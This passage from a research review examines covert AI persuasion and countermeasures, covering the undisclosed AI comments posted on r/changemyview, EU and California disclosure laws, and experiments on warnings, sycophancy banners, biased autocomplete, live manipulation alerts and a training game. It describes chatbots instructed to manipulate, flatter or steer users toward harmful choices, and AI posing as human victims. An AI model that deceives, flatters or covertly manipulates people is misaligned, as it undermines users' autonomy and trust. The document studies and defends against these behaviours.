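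The moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators argued that people came there to talk to other people, not to take part in research. The researchers replied that the subject was important enough to justify the deception, that asking for consent would have ruined the test, and that they had read every comment before posting it. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment morally and legally wrong and threatened legal action. The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

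The draft's figures are therefore a poor guide to how persuasive covert AI is. The experiment compared the AI with whichever humans happened to comment, not with people trying equally hard to persuade. A delta records that a poster said their view had changed, perhaps only slightly, on a forum where people have agreed to keep an open mind. Most importantly, no group of users knew that the comments came from AI, so the experiment can't show how much the secrecy contributed.

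A machine can pose as someone with personal experience if people don't know it is a machine. Readers judge an argument about sexual violence differently when it seems to come from a victim, and a visible AI label would immediately show that claim to be false. The experiments with labels couldn't detect this benefit of secrecy, because their messages mostly relied on facts that would have been the same from any author.

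Little else is known about covert AI persuasion in everyday life. In the eight-week study by Velez and colleagues, people knew they were using a chatbot but not that it was trying to persuade them, and the chatbot had almost no effect on their views. In *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on false health information made with AI and found very little evidence linking this information to lasting changes in behavior. Models can produce such material quickly, but that doesn't show how many people it reaches or convinces.

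### Why a label often does so little

Boissin and colleagues concluded that the facts and evidence persuaded people, and that their apparent source hardly mattered. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that models are most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence. If a chatbot gives someone three reasons to let colleges pay their athletes, she still has those reasons after she learns that a machine wrote them. To resist them, she needs to know something about college sport or have some cause to think they are false or one-sided.

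A label identifying the speaker as a machine should change the confidence of the ideal reasoner from the mathematical model only if she thinks machines choose their facts differently from people. Suppose she has become 60% confident in her café after hearing an encouraging fact, and then learns that the fact came from a machine. She should stay at 60% if she thinks machines choose facts the same way people do, and go higher if she thinks machines are fairer.

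People differ in how much they trust AI, so a label may push them in different directions. Ballot and colleagues found that within the AI group, people who thought AI was better than humans at discussing their beliefs tended to change their minds more. The correlation was 0.33, though the researchers asked for this opinion only after the conversation. If a label makes some people more suspicious and others more trusting, its average effect could be close to zero even if it affects many people. That would help explain why calling the author an expert AI didn't make the message less persuasive in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, and why a label could have a larger effect on a subject where distrust of AI is common.

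Knowing the source therefore helps only if people also know something unfavorable about it. A label could include a warning that chatbots tend to flatter their users, but neither the EU nor California requires one for chatbots in general.

### What disclosure laws require

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know from the start of the first conversation that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that it must be obvious to an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant, and that companies should interpret the exception narrowly. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

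Article 50 also requires organisations, and people acting professionally, to label deepfakes and AI-generated text published to inform the public about matters such as politics or health. The text rule doesn't apply if a knowledgeable person has properly reviewed the substance or an editor controls what appears. A campaign could publish AI-written articles without a label if its staff had properly checked them. Companies must also put machine-readable marks in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Systems already on the market in August had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

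The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) is narrower. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations, and excludes bots used only for purposes such as customer service. Operators must clearly notify users that the chatbot isn't human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must always disclose that the chatbot isn't human, and repeat this at least every three hours along with a reminder to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000.

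That law took effect on 1 January 2026. In September 2026 California passed a second law, which *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes as replacing the first law's rules for minors with much more detailed ones. The second law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and most of the new duties start on 1 July. Operators that allow children will have to assess a chatbot's risks before releasing it and switch off its long-term memory by default. These measures change the chatbot instead of relying on what the child knows about it. The California Legislature's *SB 1119* keeps the general notice for users who might be misled.

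Both sets of rules make an exception when people already know or should know that they are talking to AI, so they apply mainly where people would learn something new from a notice. The exception is sensible, but neither set requires a chatbot to reveal that somebody has instructed it to change the user's mind. Judging by the experiments, a persuasive chatbot could comply with both and lose little or none of its effect.

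Protecting people from persuasion is only one reason to require disclosure. The Commission says the notice should help people make informed decisions about using a system and judge how far to trust it. Someone who knows that a companion is a program can decide whether to confide in it, how much time to give it, and whether to look for a human friend. People on a forum can decide whether to argue with a machine, a choice the users of r/changemyview didn't have.

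## Do warnings about a model's aims and habits work?

In 2026, several teams tested warnings that a model may have instructions to persuade people or may tend to flatter them, which is more than an AI label tells them. One team found that a short warning roughly halved a chatbot's effect on political attitudes. Others found that warnings about flattery, or about biased writing suggestions, made no detectable difference. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the first warning probably reduced the effect by less than half, and the flattery study did not rule out a small benefit.

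### A warning before a political argument

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. Participants gave their view on a political question, had at least three exchanges with a model meant to shift it, and then answered again. In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing and zoning with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with a newer model, Grok 4.5.

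Before the conversation, some participants read a four-sentence warning that models make honest mistakes but can also have motives besides accuracy, that people can prompt models "to persuade or manipulate", and that models may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning therefore covered both the model's possible aim and its likely method, the selective use of evidence.

The warning reduced persuasion by 1.81 points on a 100-point scale in the housing experiment, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.89. In the second experiment it reduced persuasion by 3.23 points, which just missed statistical significance. Another group in that experiment also learned which side the model was instructed to argue for, and their attitudes moved 3.50 points less than the unwarned group's. Naming the side therefore added about 0.3 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 3 points, so the experiment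 could have missed a useful gain. Participants may also have learned little from being told the side, since it becomes obvious once the model starts arguing.

Combining the two experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut attitude change by 48.1%, with an interval from 36.8% to 59.5%. They also give the combined effect as 2.06 points. Unwarned people moved 8.42 points on average, so a 2.06-point reduction is a cut of about 24%, half the 48.1% estimate.

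The two estimates differ because they average the results differently. The average in points gives most weight to the housing experiment, which had about 500 people in each group, while the second experiment had about 27 in each group for each topic. For the percentage, Orchinik and Rand first divided each result by how far unwarned people moved in the same comparison. This makes sense in principle because a 2-point reduction means more where people moved 4 points than where they moved 20.

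With 27 people in a group, however, luck strongly affects how far the group moves. Suppose a model really moves unwarned people 8 points on some topic and warned people 6, a reduction of 25%. If the warned group moves 6 points but the unwarned group happens to move 12, the reduction looks like 50%. Dividing by the larger number also shrinks the margin of error, so this inflated result counts for more in the average. If the unwarned group happens to move only 6 points, the reduction looks like zero, but the margin of error grows and the result counts for less.

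The 48% figure also looks implausibly precise. It is more than eight standard errors from zero, while the estimate in points is only three standard errors from zero and neither experiment's estimate is more than 3.3. Dividing the same data by a noisy number can't make the evidence that much stronger, so 48% is probably too high. The 24% figure is also rough, because the interval for the 8.42 points runs from 0.5 to 16.3.

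Another problem could instead make the warning look less effective than it was. Orchinik and Rand had no group that skipped the persuasive conversation, and they point out that their before-and-after changes aren't clean measures of persuasion. The models argued against whatever view people started with, except when people started near the middle. Someone who answers 90 out of 100 may have felt unusually sure at that moment or moved the slider carelessly, and will probably answer a little lower next time even if nothing persuades them. Because the model was arguing for a lower number, this drift gets counted as persuasion, but a warning presumably can't reduce it. If 2 of the 8.42 points were drift, real persuasion would be 6.42 points, and a reduction of 2.06 points would be 32% of it instead of 24%.

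The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still sound, because the warning was randomly assigned. But someone who has just read that models manipulate people may not want to admit that a model changed her mind. The housing experiment partly avoids this problem, because its outcome included which of two charities people chose to receive a $100 donation, as well as four ratings.

The warning did not significantly change people's trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100 (interval −2.35 to +0.69). Cheng and colleagues found almost the opposite with an AI label, which lowered people's opinion of an adviser but did not detectably weaken its influence. The two measures differ, though, and someone could distrust the model she has just argued with and still trust AI in general.

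### A banner above a flattering chatbot

A warning about flattery did much less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, June 2026) reported an experiment with 2,610 people who had been in a dispute, for example because they had excluded someone. Each discussed the dispute over eight turns with a November 2024 version of GPT-4o instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified.

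Three groups saw a banner above the chat for the whole conversation, and a fourth saw none. The first group read that the chatbot was AI. The second also read that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third read both of these statements and that this behavior had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on anything measured. Both sycophancy banners slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot, how objective they thought it was, and how likely they were to use it again, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. They didn't significantly reduce how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

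The next table gives each banner's effect on people's judgment of their own dispute, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals. Positive numbers mean the banner helped.

| Banner | Less sure of being in the right | More willing to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 0.05 (−0.06 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| AI and sycophancy | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.19) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
| AI, sycophancy and its harms | 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.20) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

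None of these effects is statistically significant. But to conclude that a banner didn't work, Ibrahim and colleagues had also required the whole interval to fall below 0.15 standard deviations, the smallest effect they had decided would matter. Only two of the six results clearly pass. Both are for willingness to repair the relationship, one with the AI-only banner and the other with the banner that mentioned harms. The AI-only banner's interval for feeling in the right ends right at the threshold. The other three intervals extend past it, including both for the banner that warned about sycophancy without mentioning its harms. The study therefore rules out large benefits, but its title claims more.

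The gap between what people thought of the chatbot and how it influenced them is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. The banner that mentioned harms lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations and people's sense of being in the right by 0.09. Only the first effect is statistically significant, but the two are almost the same size. The banner didn't change people's willingness to repair the relationship, which fits the title better.

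Everyone in the experiment talked to the flattering chatbot, so the share of the flattery's effect that a banner removed can't be calculated directly. Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiment allows a rough estimate. In that experiment, a flattering chatbot left people feeling 1.04 points more in the right, on a 7-point scale, than a critical one did. If the standard deviation is about 1.5 points, the banner that mentioned harms closed about 13% of that gap, or about 29% at the top of its interval. A reduction of that size would help someone like the woman with the café plan, but she still couldn't safely rely on the chatbot's praise.

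Ibrahim and colleagues note that their findings are similar to those of Marvel and Ju's *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models* (2026), in which warning labels didn't stop sycophantic chatbots from making people overconfident in political discussions.

### A warning about biased autocomplete

Some AI tools influence people without a conversation. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested autocomplete, which suggests how to continue a sentence as someone types. Across two experiments, 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues, some of them with an assistant that favored one side. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view," and the assistant suggested adding that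 it should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in education. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5 and suggested phrases of about 24 words, which people could accept with the tab key. People who used it ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026). The effect was weaker in a third group, who read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing.

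The second experiment tested the warnings. The researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the assistant ran on GPT-4. The researchers told some people that the assistant was biased before the writing task, and told others straight after it. Attitudes moved towards the assistant's position in both groups, and Williams-Ceci told Dolan that neither measure had made "any dent" in the shift.

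Press accounts describe the warning differently. Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, the senior researcher, Mor Naaman, recalls telling people "to be careful" because the AI was biased. The difference matters because only a notice about bias gives people reason to expect that the errors will all favor one side.

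This experiment, too, could have missed a moderate benefit. If the researchers split people evenly into four groups, and attitude changes had a standard deviation of about one point, it could have failed to detect a one-third reduction in a half-point shift from the warning.

The debriefing failed even though it came when people could still have corrected their opinions. Apparently they didn't, or couldn't tell which opinions to correct. Most people who used the assistant denied that it had influenced them, and about three quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

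### How much do the results disagree?

On a common scale, the two results are much closer than "cut by half" and "no influence" suggest, because the first phrase describes a share of the persuasion effect and the second is a judgment about statistical significance. The sample size and margin of error in the housing experiment imply that Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced persuasion by about 0.15 standard deviations or slightly less. Ibrahim and colleagues' two sycophancy banners reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, and both intervals include 0.15.

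So warnings may reduce the effect by similar amounts in both settings but remove different shares of it. For example, a hypothetical warning that reduced persuasion by 0.1 standard deviations would remove a third of an effect of 0.3, but only a seventh of an effect of 0.7. A flattering chatbot that agrees with someone about her own dispute may have more influence on her to begin with.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the autocomplete warning doesn't seem to have helped at all, and one sycophancy banner had almost no effect on willingness to repair the relationship. The studies also differed in several ways that could matter.

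| | Orchinik and Rand | Ibrahim and colleagues | Williams-Ceci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people judged | A public policy or social issue | Their own behavior in a dispute | A public policy issue |
| The model's position | Usually against the user | With the user | Fixed by topic |
| Visible opponent | Yes | No | No |
| Time of warning | Before the conversation | Throughout | Before or after writing |
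| Who wrote the biased words | The model | The model | Partly the user |
| Benefit of warning | Clear, perhaps a quarter to a half | Small or none | None detected |

The research on forewarning best explains the results of the first two studies. Wood and Quinn concluded that warnings work by making people think of reasons for their existing view. If so, a warning should help someone when a model argues against her view of zoning, but not when it tells her she was right to leave a friend off the guest list.

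Marvel and Ju's result supports this explanation over the simpler one that warnings protect people's opinions about politics but not about themselves. Their sycophantic chatbots discussed politics, and the labels still failed. The comparison is loose, because Marvel and Ju studied overconfidence, while Orchinik and Rand studied attitude change.

Autocomplete needs a different explanation, since it didn't simply agree with the writer. People who have read that the tool is biased may still miss the slant in its suggestions, because the suggestions look like help with a sentence and the writer is busy thinking about what to write next. Persuasion is easier to recognise when a chatbot keeps arguing for the other side.

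Writing the words oneself could also matter. The researchers randomly assigned people to the static list or the assistant, so the list's weaker effect is good evidence that writing with the assistant adds to its influence. But about 30% of those who had the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci suggested that people may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily. She said the experiments weren't designed to distinguish between these explanations.

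*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with an opinionated assistant, suggests why a warning could fail. Writers stopped searching their memories for ideas and instead evaluated and developed the assistant's ideas. If warnings work by making people recall their own reasons, they will do little for writers who have stopped searching for them.

Timing alone doesn't explain which warnings worked. A warning given in advance helped against political arguments but not against autocomplete, and a banner that stayed on the screen did little against flattery.

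Warnings may also fail because they repeat what people already know. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made choices in 30 settings. The AI's advice was sycophantic, yet it narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, it narrowed the gap less. Conlon and Schwardmann interpret this to mean that people allow for a chatbot's usual level of flattery but don't fully adjust when a particular reply contains more of it. If so, people would benefit more from knowing how much a particular reply flatters them than from a general warning that chatbots flatter people.

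Telling people a model's error rate might help. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, gave people AI recommendations in a medical setting and told them what percentage were wrong. People were less likely to follow incorrect suggestions when this was described as a risk of error rather than a rate of accuracy. However, a medical recommendation can be plainly wrong, and there is usually no comparable error rate for praise of a business plan or an argument about zoning.

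Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, that people may think the warning applies to others, or that the banner may make people think they understand the system when they don't. The first explanation fits the ratings, but the experiment didn't test any of the three.

Almost none of the explanations for the disagreement has been tested directly. The researchers varied some details at random, such as whether a warning named the model's side or mentioned harms, but nobody gave the same warning to people whose model agreed with them and people whose model argued against them. Such an experiment would be easy to run and could use one model and one set of topics, with a group for each combination of warning and the model's stance, plus groups that have a neutral conversation.

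### Alerts during the conversation

If people fail to notice persuasion, software could point it out to them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) built a chat window that does this and tested it on 488 Americans. Each participant chose a topic and asked a chatbot running on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite for advice. The chatbot had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as high-risk decisions if they asked about managing money.

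After the chatbot's third reply, 238 of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, a small tag appeared under any reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking the reply highlighted the phrase, named the tactic, and explained how it might work on the reader and what hidden aim it might serve. Participants could also see a summary of the whole conversation.

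People with these alerts moved 3.3 points out of 100 towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people without them. The alerts therefore reduced the shift by 78%, and the interval for the 12-point difference runs from about 8 to 16 points. People with the alerts also rated the chatbot's intentions lower, at 3.5 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.0 for people without them.

This is by far the largest benefit in any of these studies, and it supports the idea that warnings work best when people can see the persuasion they face. But the participants got a warning, a tutorial, tags, explanations and a summary all at once, so it is unclear which helped. The alerts also showed participants what the researchers thought of the chatbot's advice, and some may have answered accordingly.

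People who were alerted to the manipulation didn't always resist it. Smith and colleagues classified all 1,927 messages that these people sent. In 40.5%, people simply carried on with the conversation. They argued with the chatbot's claims in 28.4% and challenged its motives in only 4.6%. The more often people resisted, the less their beliefs tended to change, though those who resisted more may have been harder to persuade in the first place.

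The biggest obstacle to using this system elsewhere is that the chatbot supplied the information for the alerts. Before each reply, it wrote a plan stating its tactic and hidden aim, and the chat window took its tags from that plan. A company that wanted to manipulate its customers would be unlikely to share such plans. Smith and colleagues also tried having a language model detect the tactics from the conversation alone, but its answers matched those of human reviewers little better than chance. The two reviewers agreed only moderately with each other.

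*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experimental tool that runs independently of the chatbot. A separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each exchange and looked for five kinds of manipulation, including flattery, favoring a brand and pretending to have human experiences. When it detected one, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked and asked the user to think again.

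The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation about social media with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. At each of ten fixed points, the chatbot used one of the five kinds of manipulation and offered the participant a choice. For instance, it praised one hotel as a boutique gem and described a cheaper, better-rated one in a single plain sentence.

Participants who had no help took the option the chatbot favored 71.7% of the time. Alerts that people could dismiss lowered this rate to 53.7%, the only significant improvement. Among people with these alerts, 13% chose the worse hotel, compared with half of those without help. The overall rate was 63.0% for people who had to answer the alerts in writing and 60.0% for those who read about the five tactics beforehand. Adding an exercise in writing a manipulative message to the reading made almost no difference, at 59.3%.

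It is too early to conclude that live alerts work better than advance warnings, because each group had only 30 people and the effect of the briefings narrowly missed statistical significance. The rates also don't measure manipulation alone. When the chatbot complimented users and then made a suggestion, they accepted it 77% of the time. Many might have accepted it without the compliment, and the experiment had no honest chatbot for comparison.

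The alerts changed people's choices without making them better at spotting manipulation. Participants could flag any message that seemed manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the ten, and none of the interventions significantly increased flagging. People with dismissable alerts didn't report noticing more manipulation afterwards either. Perhaps the barking dog made them hesitate before accepting a suggestion. Poonsiriwong and colleagues warn that someone with bad motives could use such a tool to steer people's decisions.

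### Why the benefit may fade

Research on computer security has found that users pay less attention to a warning each time they see it, which is called habituation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite evidence that changing a warning's appearance slows habituation, and that people are less likely to ignore a warning if it doesn't interrupt what they are doing. Neither live-alert experiment tested habituation, since each lasted a single session. Orchinik and Rand's participants also read their warning only once, right before the conversation it applied to. Regular users would probably soon stop noticing a permanent banner like the ones Ibrahim and colleagues tested.

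False alarms should make habituation worse. In the group with dismissable alerts, AI Watchdog caught nearly nine of the ten planned manipulations per person, but also raised about four alarms on the 18 other replies. Human reviewers found manipulation in only 2% of such replies, so most of those alarms were probably mistaken. That many false alarms may be tolerable when a third of replies are manipulative. If only one in a hundred were manipulative, the same error rates would produce about 26 false alarms for every correct one, and a sensible user would soon ignore the alerts.

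Smith and colleagues tried to limit the interruptions. They interviewed 12 people who had used an early version and found that a detailed panel beside the chat overwhelmed people, who rarely used it. The final version interrupts the conversation once, and people can choose to open the rest of the information.

They also worry that alerts could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot, when it might be better to close it and ask somebody else. Their experiment couldn't show whether alerts make people leave, because everyone had to send at least seven messages.

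## Does teaching people how models are trained make them harder to persuade?

Regular users may soon stop noticing a warning, but they could use what they learn from a lesson in every conversation. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a lesson on how developers train language models in a December 2025 experiment. The lesson seems to have made people harder to persuade, but the evidence is thin, and the lesson covered persuasion as well as training.

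### Playing the part of a language model

The lesson is a game of about 15 minutes called LLMimic. The player takes the role of a language model and goes through three stages of training, with three tasks in each.

In pretraining, players see the start of a sentence and several possible next words, each with a probability, and pick the word that continues it best. A number called the loss, which measures how badly the model is predicting, starts at 5 and drops when they choose well. Two other tasks show how a model can learn gender stereotypes and manipulative language from its training text.

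Players then imitate example answers, as a model does in the second stage of training. One example suggests that New York was once considered the capital of the United States. Players must then name the capital, and the correct answer in the game is New York, because a model at this stage copies its examples, including bad ones. In another task, players produce a persuasive message about losing weight.

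In the last stage, players choose which of two answers a reward model ranks higher. In one task, that is the answer that refuses a harmful request. In the other two, it is the persuasive answer, which appeals to the user's emotions or draws on personal details.

The comparison group watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI. Chance decided who got the game and who got the video, and then which of three chatbots each person met:

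- **Donation.** People had an imaginary $100, and the chatbot asked them to give some of it to the charity Save the Children.
- **Money solicitation.** People again had an imaginary $100. The chatbot had instructions to manipulate them into handing it over, for no particular cause. OpenAI designed this task to test how manipulative its models are.
- **Hotel.** People chose a hotel in Midtown New York on a budget of $200 a night. The chatbot showed them five at a time and promoted one of them as "Featured".

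Fan and colleagues counted people as persuaded if they gave any money or chose the hotel the chatbot promoted. They name GPT-4o as the chatbots' model in the main text but GPT-4.1 in an appendix. Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

### Fewer people persuaded, but not by much

Of 469 Americans who began the study, 274 remained after dropouts and attention checks. The table gives the number persuaded in each group. The odds ratios adjust for differences between people, such as education and experience with AI.

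| Scenario | Persuaded after the video | Persuaded after the game | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation | 41 of 54 (75.9%) | 36 of 52 (69.2%) | 0.63 |
| Money solicitation | 11 of 34 (32.4%) | 11 of 42 (26.2%) | 0.68 |
| Hotel | 27 of 45 (60.0%) | 21 of 47 (44.7%) | 0.52 |
| All three | 79 of 133 (59.4%) | 68 of 141 (48.2%) | 0.58 |

The overall odds ratio of 0.58 means that the game lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42%, not the number of people persuaded. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the money-solicitation scenario, 32.4% of the video group handed over money, so the odds were 0.324 ÷ 0.676, or 0.48. Multiplying by 0.58 gives odds of 0.28, or a probability of about 22%. This only illustrates the arithmetic, since the actual figure in that scenario was 26.2%, and none of the three scenarios showed a statistically significant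 effect by itself.

The combined result is barely significant (p = .045, confidence interval 0.34 to 0.99), and only with the adjustments. Comparing the counts in the table within each scenario, with no other adjustment, gives an odds ratio of about 0.65 and a p-value of about .10. Adjusting is a legitimate way to reduce noise, and Fan and colleagues registered their study in advance. But in a second analysis of their own data, the game's overall effect had a p-value of .053, so different decisions by a few participants could have changed whether the result was significant.

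The experiment was also small for the effect it was meant to detect. If the game really lowers the share of people persuaded by 10 percentage points, an unadjusted comparison of this size would show a significant difference less than 40% of the time. Small experiments that do reach significance tend to overstate the effect, because chance has usually enlarged the measured difference.

The game lowered the share of people persuaded from about 58% to 48%, after adjusting for the slightly larger share of its players who faced the money solicitation, where few people paid. It is unclear how much of the chatbot's influence this removed, because no group made its choice without a persuader. If nobody would have paid or picked the promoted hotel without the chatbot's urging, the game removed about 16% of that influence. If 30% would have done so anyway, it removed about a third.

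Imaginary money makes both giving and refusing too easy. Among people in the video group who donated, the average gift was $63 of the $100, much more than most people would give of real money. Someone who has just played a game about AI persuasion can also guess what the researchers hope she will do next, and can do it without losing anything. In the money solicitation, both groups also read that the chatbot might try to get their money and that they shouldn't give it away easily, so any benefit of the game there was in addition to the effect of that warning.

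### Training or tactics?

The result is hard to interpret, mainly because four of the nine tasks were about persuasion or manipulation. Players learned that a model can appeal to emotion and use personal details, and they produced a persuasive message themselves, much as players of inoculation games do. They may have resisted the chatbot because they recognised its tactics, and might have done just as well without learning about pretraining or reward models.

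It isn't clear that the 15-minute game works any better than a plain warning. A standard conversion turns the game's odds ratio of 0.58 into a reduction of about 0.30 standard deviations, with an interval from roughly 0.01 to 0.59. Orchinik and Rand's four-sentence warning reduced persuasion by about 0.15 standard deviations in their housing experiment, which is well inside that interval.

Fan and colleagues looked for the reason the game worked. Before using the chatbot, everyone rated their own AI literacy on ten questions, for up to 70 points in total. Players averaged 55.2 and people who had watched the video averaged 51.4. The biggest gain was in how well people thought they could explain how AI is trained, which rose from 4.4 to 5.5 on a 7-point scale. Players and the video group gave similar ratings for whether they would notice AI influencing them and whether they could prevent it.

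Feeling better informed can't explain the game's effect. People who rated their literacy higher did not give in less often, and the rise in self-rated literacy accounted for about 7% of the effect, a share indistinguishable from zero. Trust can't explain the effect either, because it fell by about the same amount in both groups.

This means the experiment offers no direct evidence that learning about training was what protected people. It doesn't rule out that understanding how models work helps, since people can rate their understanding highly without having much of it, and a small study can miss a real link.

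Some of the other ratings fit poorly with the view that knowledge lowers people's opinion of a chatbot but leaves its influence intact. In the hotel scenario, players rated the chatbot as more persuasive than the video group did (5.2 compared with 4.4 out of 7) and were more likely to feel they had enough information to decide, but fewer of them chose the hotel it was promoting. They also spent an average of 9.5 minutes with it, compared with 7.0 for the video group, so perhaps they were comparing the hotels more carefully. This is weak evidence at most, because there were only 92 people and the difference in their choices wasn't significant.

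To find out whether knowledge of training protects people by itself, researchers could make four versions of the game, equally long and equally entertaining:

- **Training only.** Players go through the same three stages, but with examples about recipes, translation and grammar. They learn that the reward model favors answers people like, and have to work out for themselves that people might like flattery or a one-sided argument.
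- **Tactics only.** Players take the part of a salesperson and practise emotional appeals and personalised pitches. They learn nothing about language models.
- **Both.** This is LLMimic as it stands.
- **Neither.** Players learn about something unrelated, such as how bees make honey.

Participants in each version would then be randomly assigned to talk to a persuasive chatbot or a neutral one. If the training-only group resisted persuasion better than the group that learned about bees, that would suggest that knowing how models work protects people. If only the two groups that learned tactics resisted better, LLMimic would seem to work more as a warning about persuasion than as a lesson in how models work.

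Such an experiment would need about 400 people in each of the two groups being compared to detect a 10-point difference in the share persuaded, and about 1,600 in each to detect a 5-point difference. Measuring protection properly would take more people, because it also requires the neutral conversations. This would be expensive but feasible, given that Hackenburg and colleagues recruited nearly 77,000 people for their experiments on political persuasion.

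### Lessons and wrong answers

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) tested another lesson that explained how ChatGPT works without covering persuasion, but it measured whether pupils relied too much on ChatGPT when it was wrong. The study involved 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. Nineteen of them read a text explaining that ChatGPT predicts the next word and doesn't think or experience the world as people do. The text also showed examples of mistakes and invented facts, and gave tips on writing prompts and checking answers. The other 17 read only a general introduction to ChatGPT.

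Both groups then solved eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of GPT-4o's answer. Half the answers were wrong. Pupils who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They also rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, compared with 19.1%, and that difference was significant. Rejecting a correct answer hurt pupils' performance, because they then had to choose from a list that left it out.

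The study's title is stronger than its evidence supports. The spread of the results implies a margin of error of about 20 points for pupils' reliance on wrong answers, so the lesson could have cut that reliance by nearly half or raised it by almost a quarter. The measured reduction was 0.25 standard deviations, close to the 0.30 that Fan and colleagues found for LLMimic. The two studies may have reached opposite conclusions about whether the teaching worked mainly because the LLMimic study had more than seven times as many participants.

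The test also gave pupils little chance to use what they had learned. The lesson advised them to ask the same question several times in different words. It suggested asking neutrally for an evaluation of a text, because asking whether it is well written may nudge ChatGPT towards saying yes. This advice could help the woman with the café plan. But the pupils were looking at screenshots, so they couldn't ask ChatGPT anything. They could only check the reasoning, and the lesson didn't lead them to spend any longer doing so.

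Relying on a wrong answer is related to being persuaded, because in both cases someone gives a model's output more weight than it deserves. They differ because a pupil may accept an answer to save effort, without having held a view beforehand or feeling convinced afterwards. To measure persuasion, Puppart and Aru would have needed a group that solved the puzzles without seeing ChatGPT's answers.

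The two problems also call for different knowledge. If a chatbot miscalculates the café owner's loan repayments, knowing that models make mistakes gives her a reason to check the figure with a calculator. If it describes her plan as distinctive, she has no calculation to check. So a lesson about errors could fail on maths puzzles and still help against persuasion, or the other way round.

Research on lessons about AI began before ChatGPT existed, and some early results were encouraging. Puppart and Aru describe a 2021 experiment in which Chiang and Yin cautioned people that an AI system does worse on unfamiliar data, and a 2023 experiment in which Morrill and Noetel gave people a five-minute text on AI. Both texts made people less likely to rely on wrong advice. Chiang and Yin continued this work in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*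 (2022), which examines how lessons in machine learning affect how ordinary people use a model. These studies concern AI advisers that give predictions, which may be wrong, but don't argue with a user who hesitates.

### Feeling less able to resist

A lesson can also change how vulnerable people feel. In *The Impact of Persuasion Literacy Training on Anthropomorphization, Privacy, and Self-Determined Interactions*, Markus, Baumann and colleagues (2025) developed two online lessons of about 25 minutes each on voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. They tested the lessons on 36 and 34 German university students, who rated themselves before and after.

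The lesson given to the group of 36 covered why people respond to machines as if they were human, the computer experiments of the 1990s, and the risk of trusting or confiding in an assistant too much. Afterwards, students rated their understanding of how assistants influence people more highly and trusted assistants less. But their confidence that they could avoid being influenced fell from 3.42 to 3.00 on a 5-point scale.

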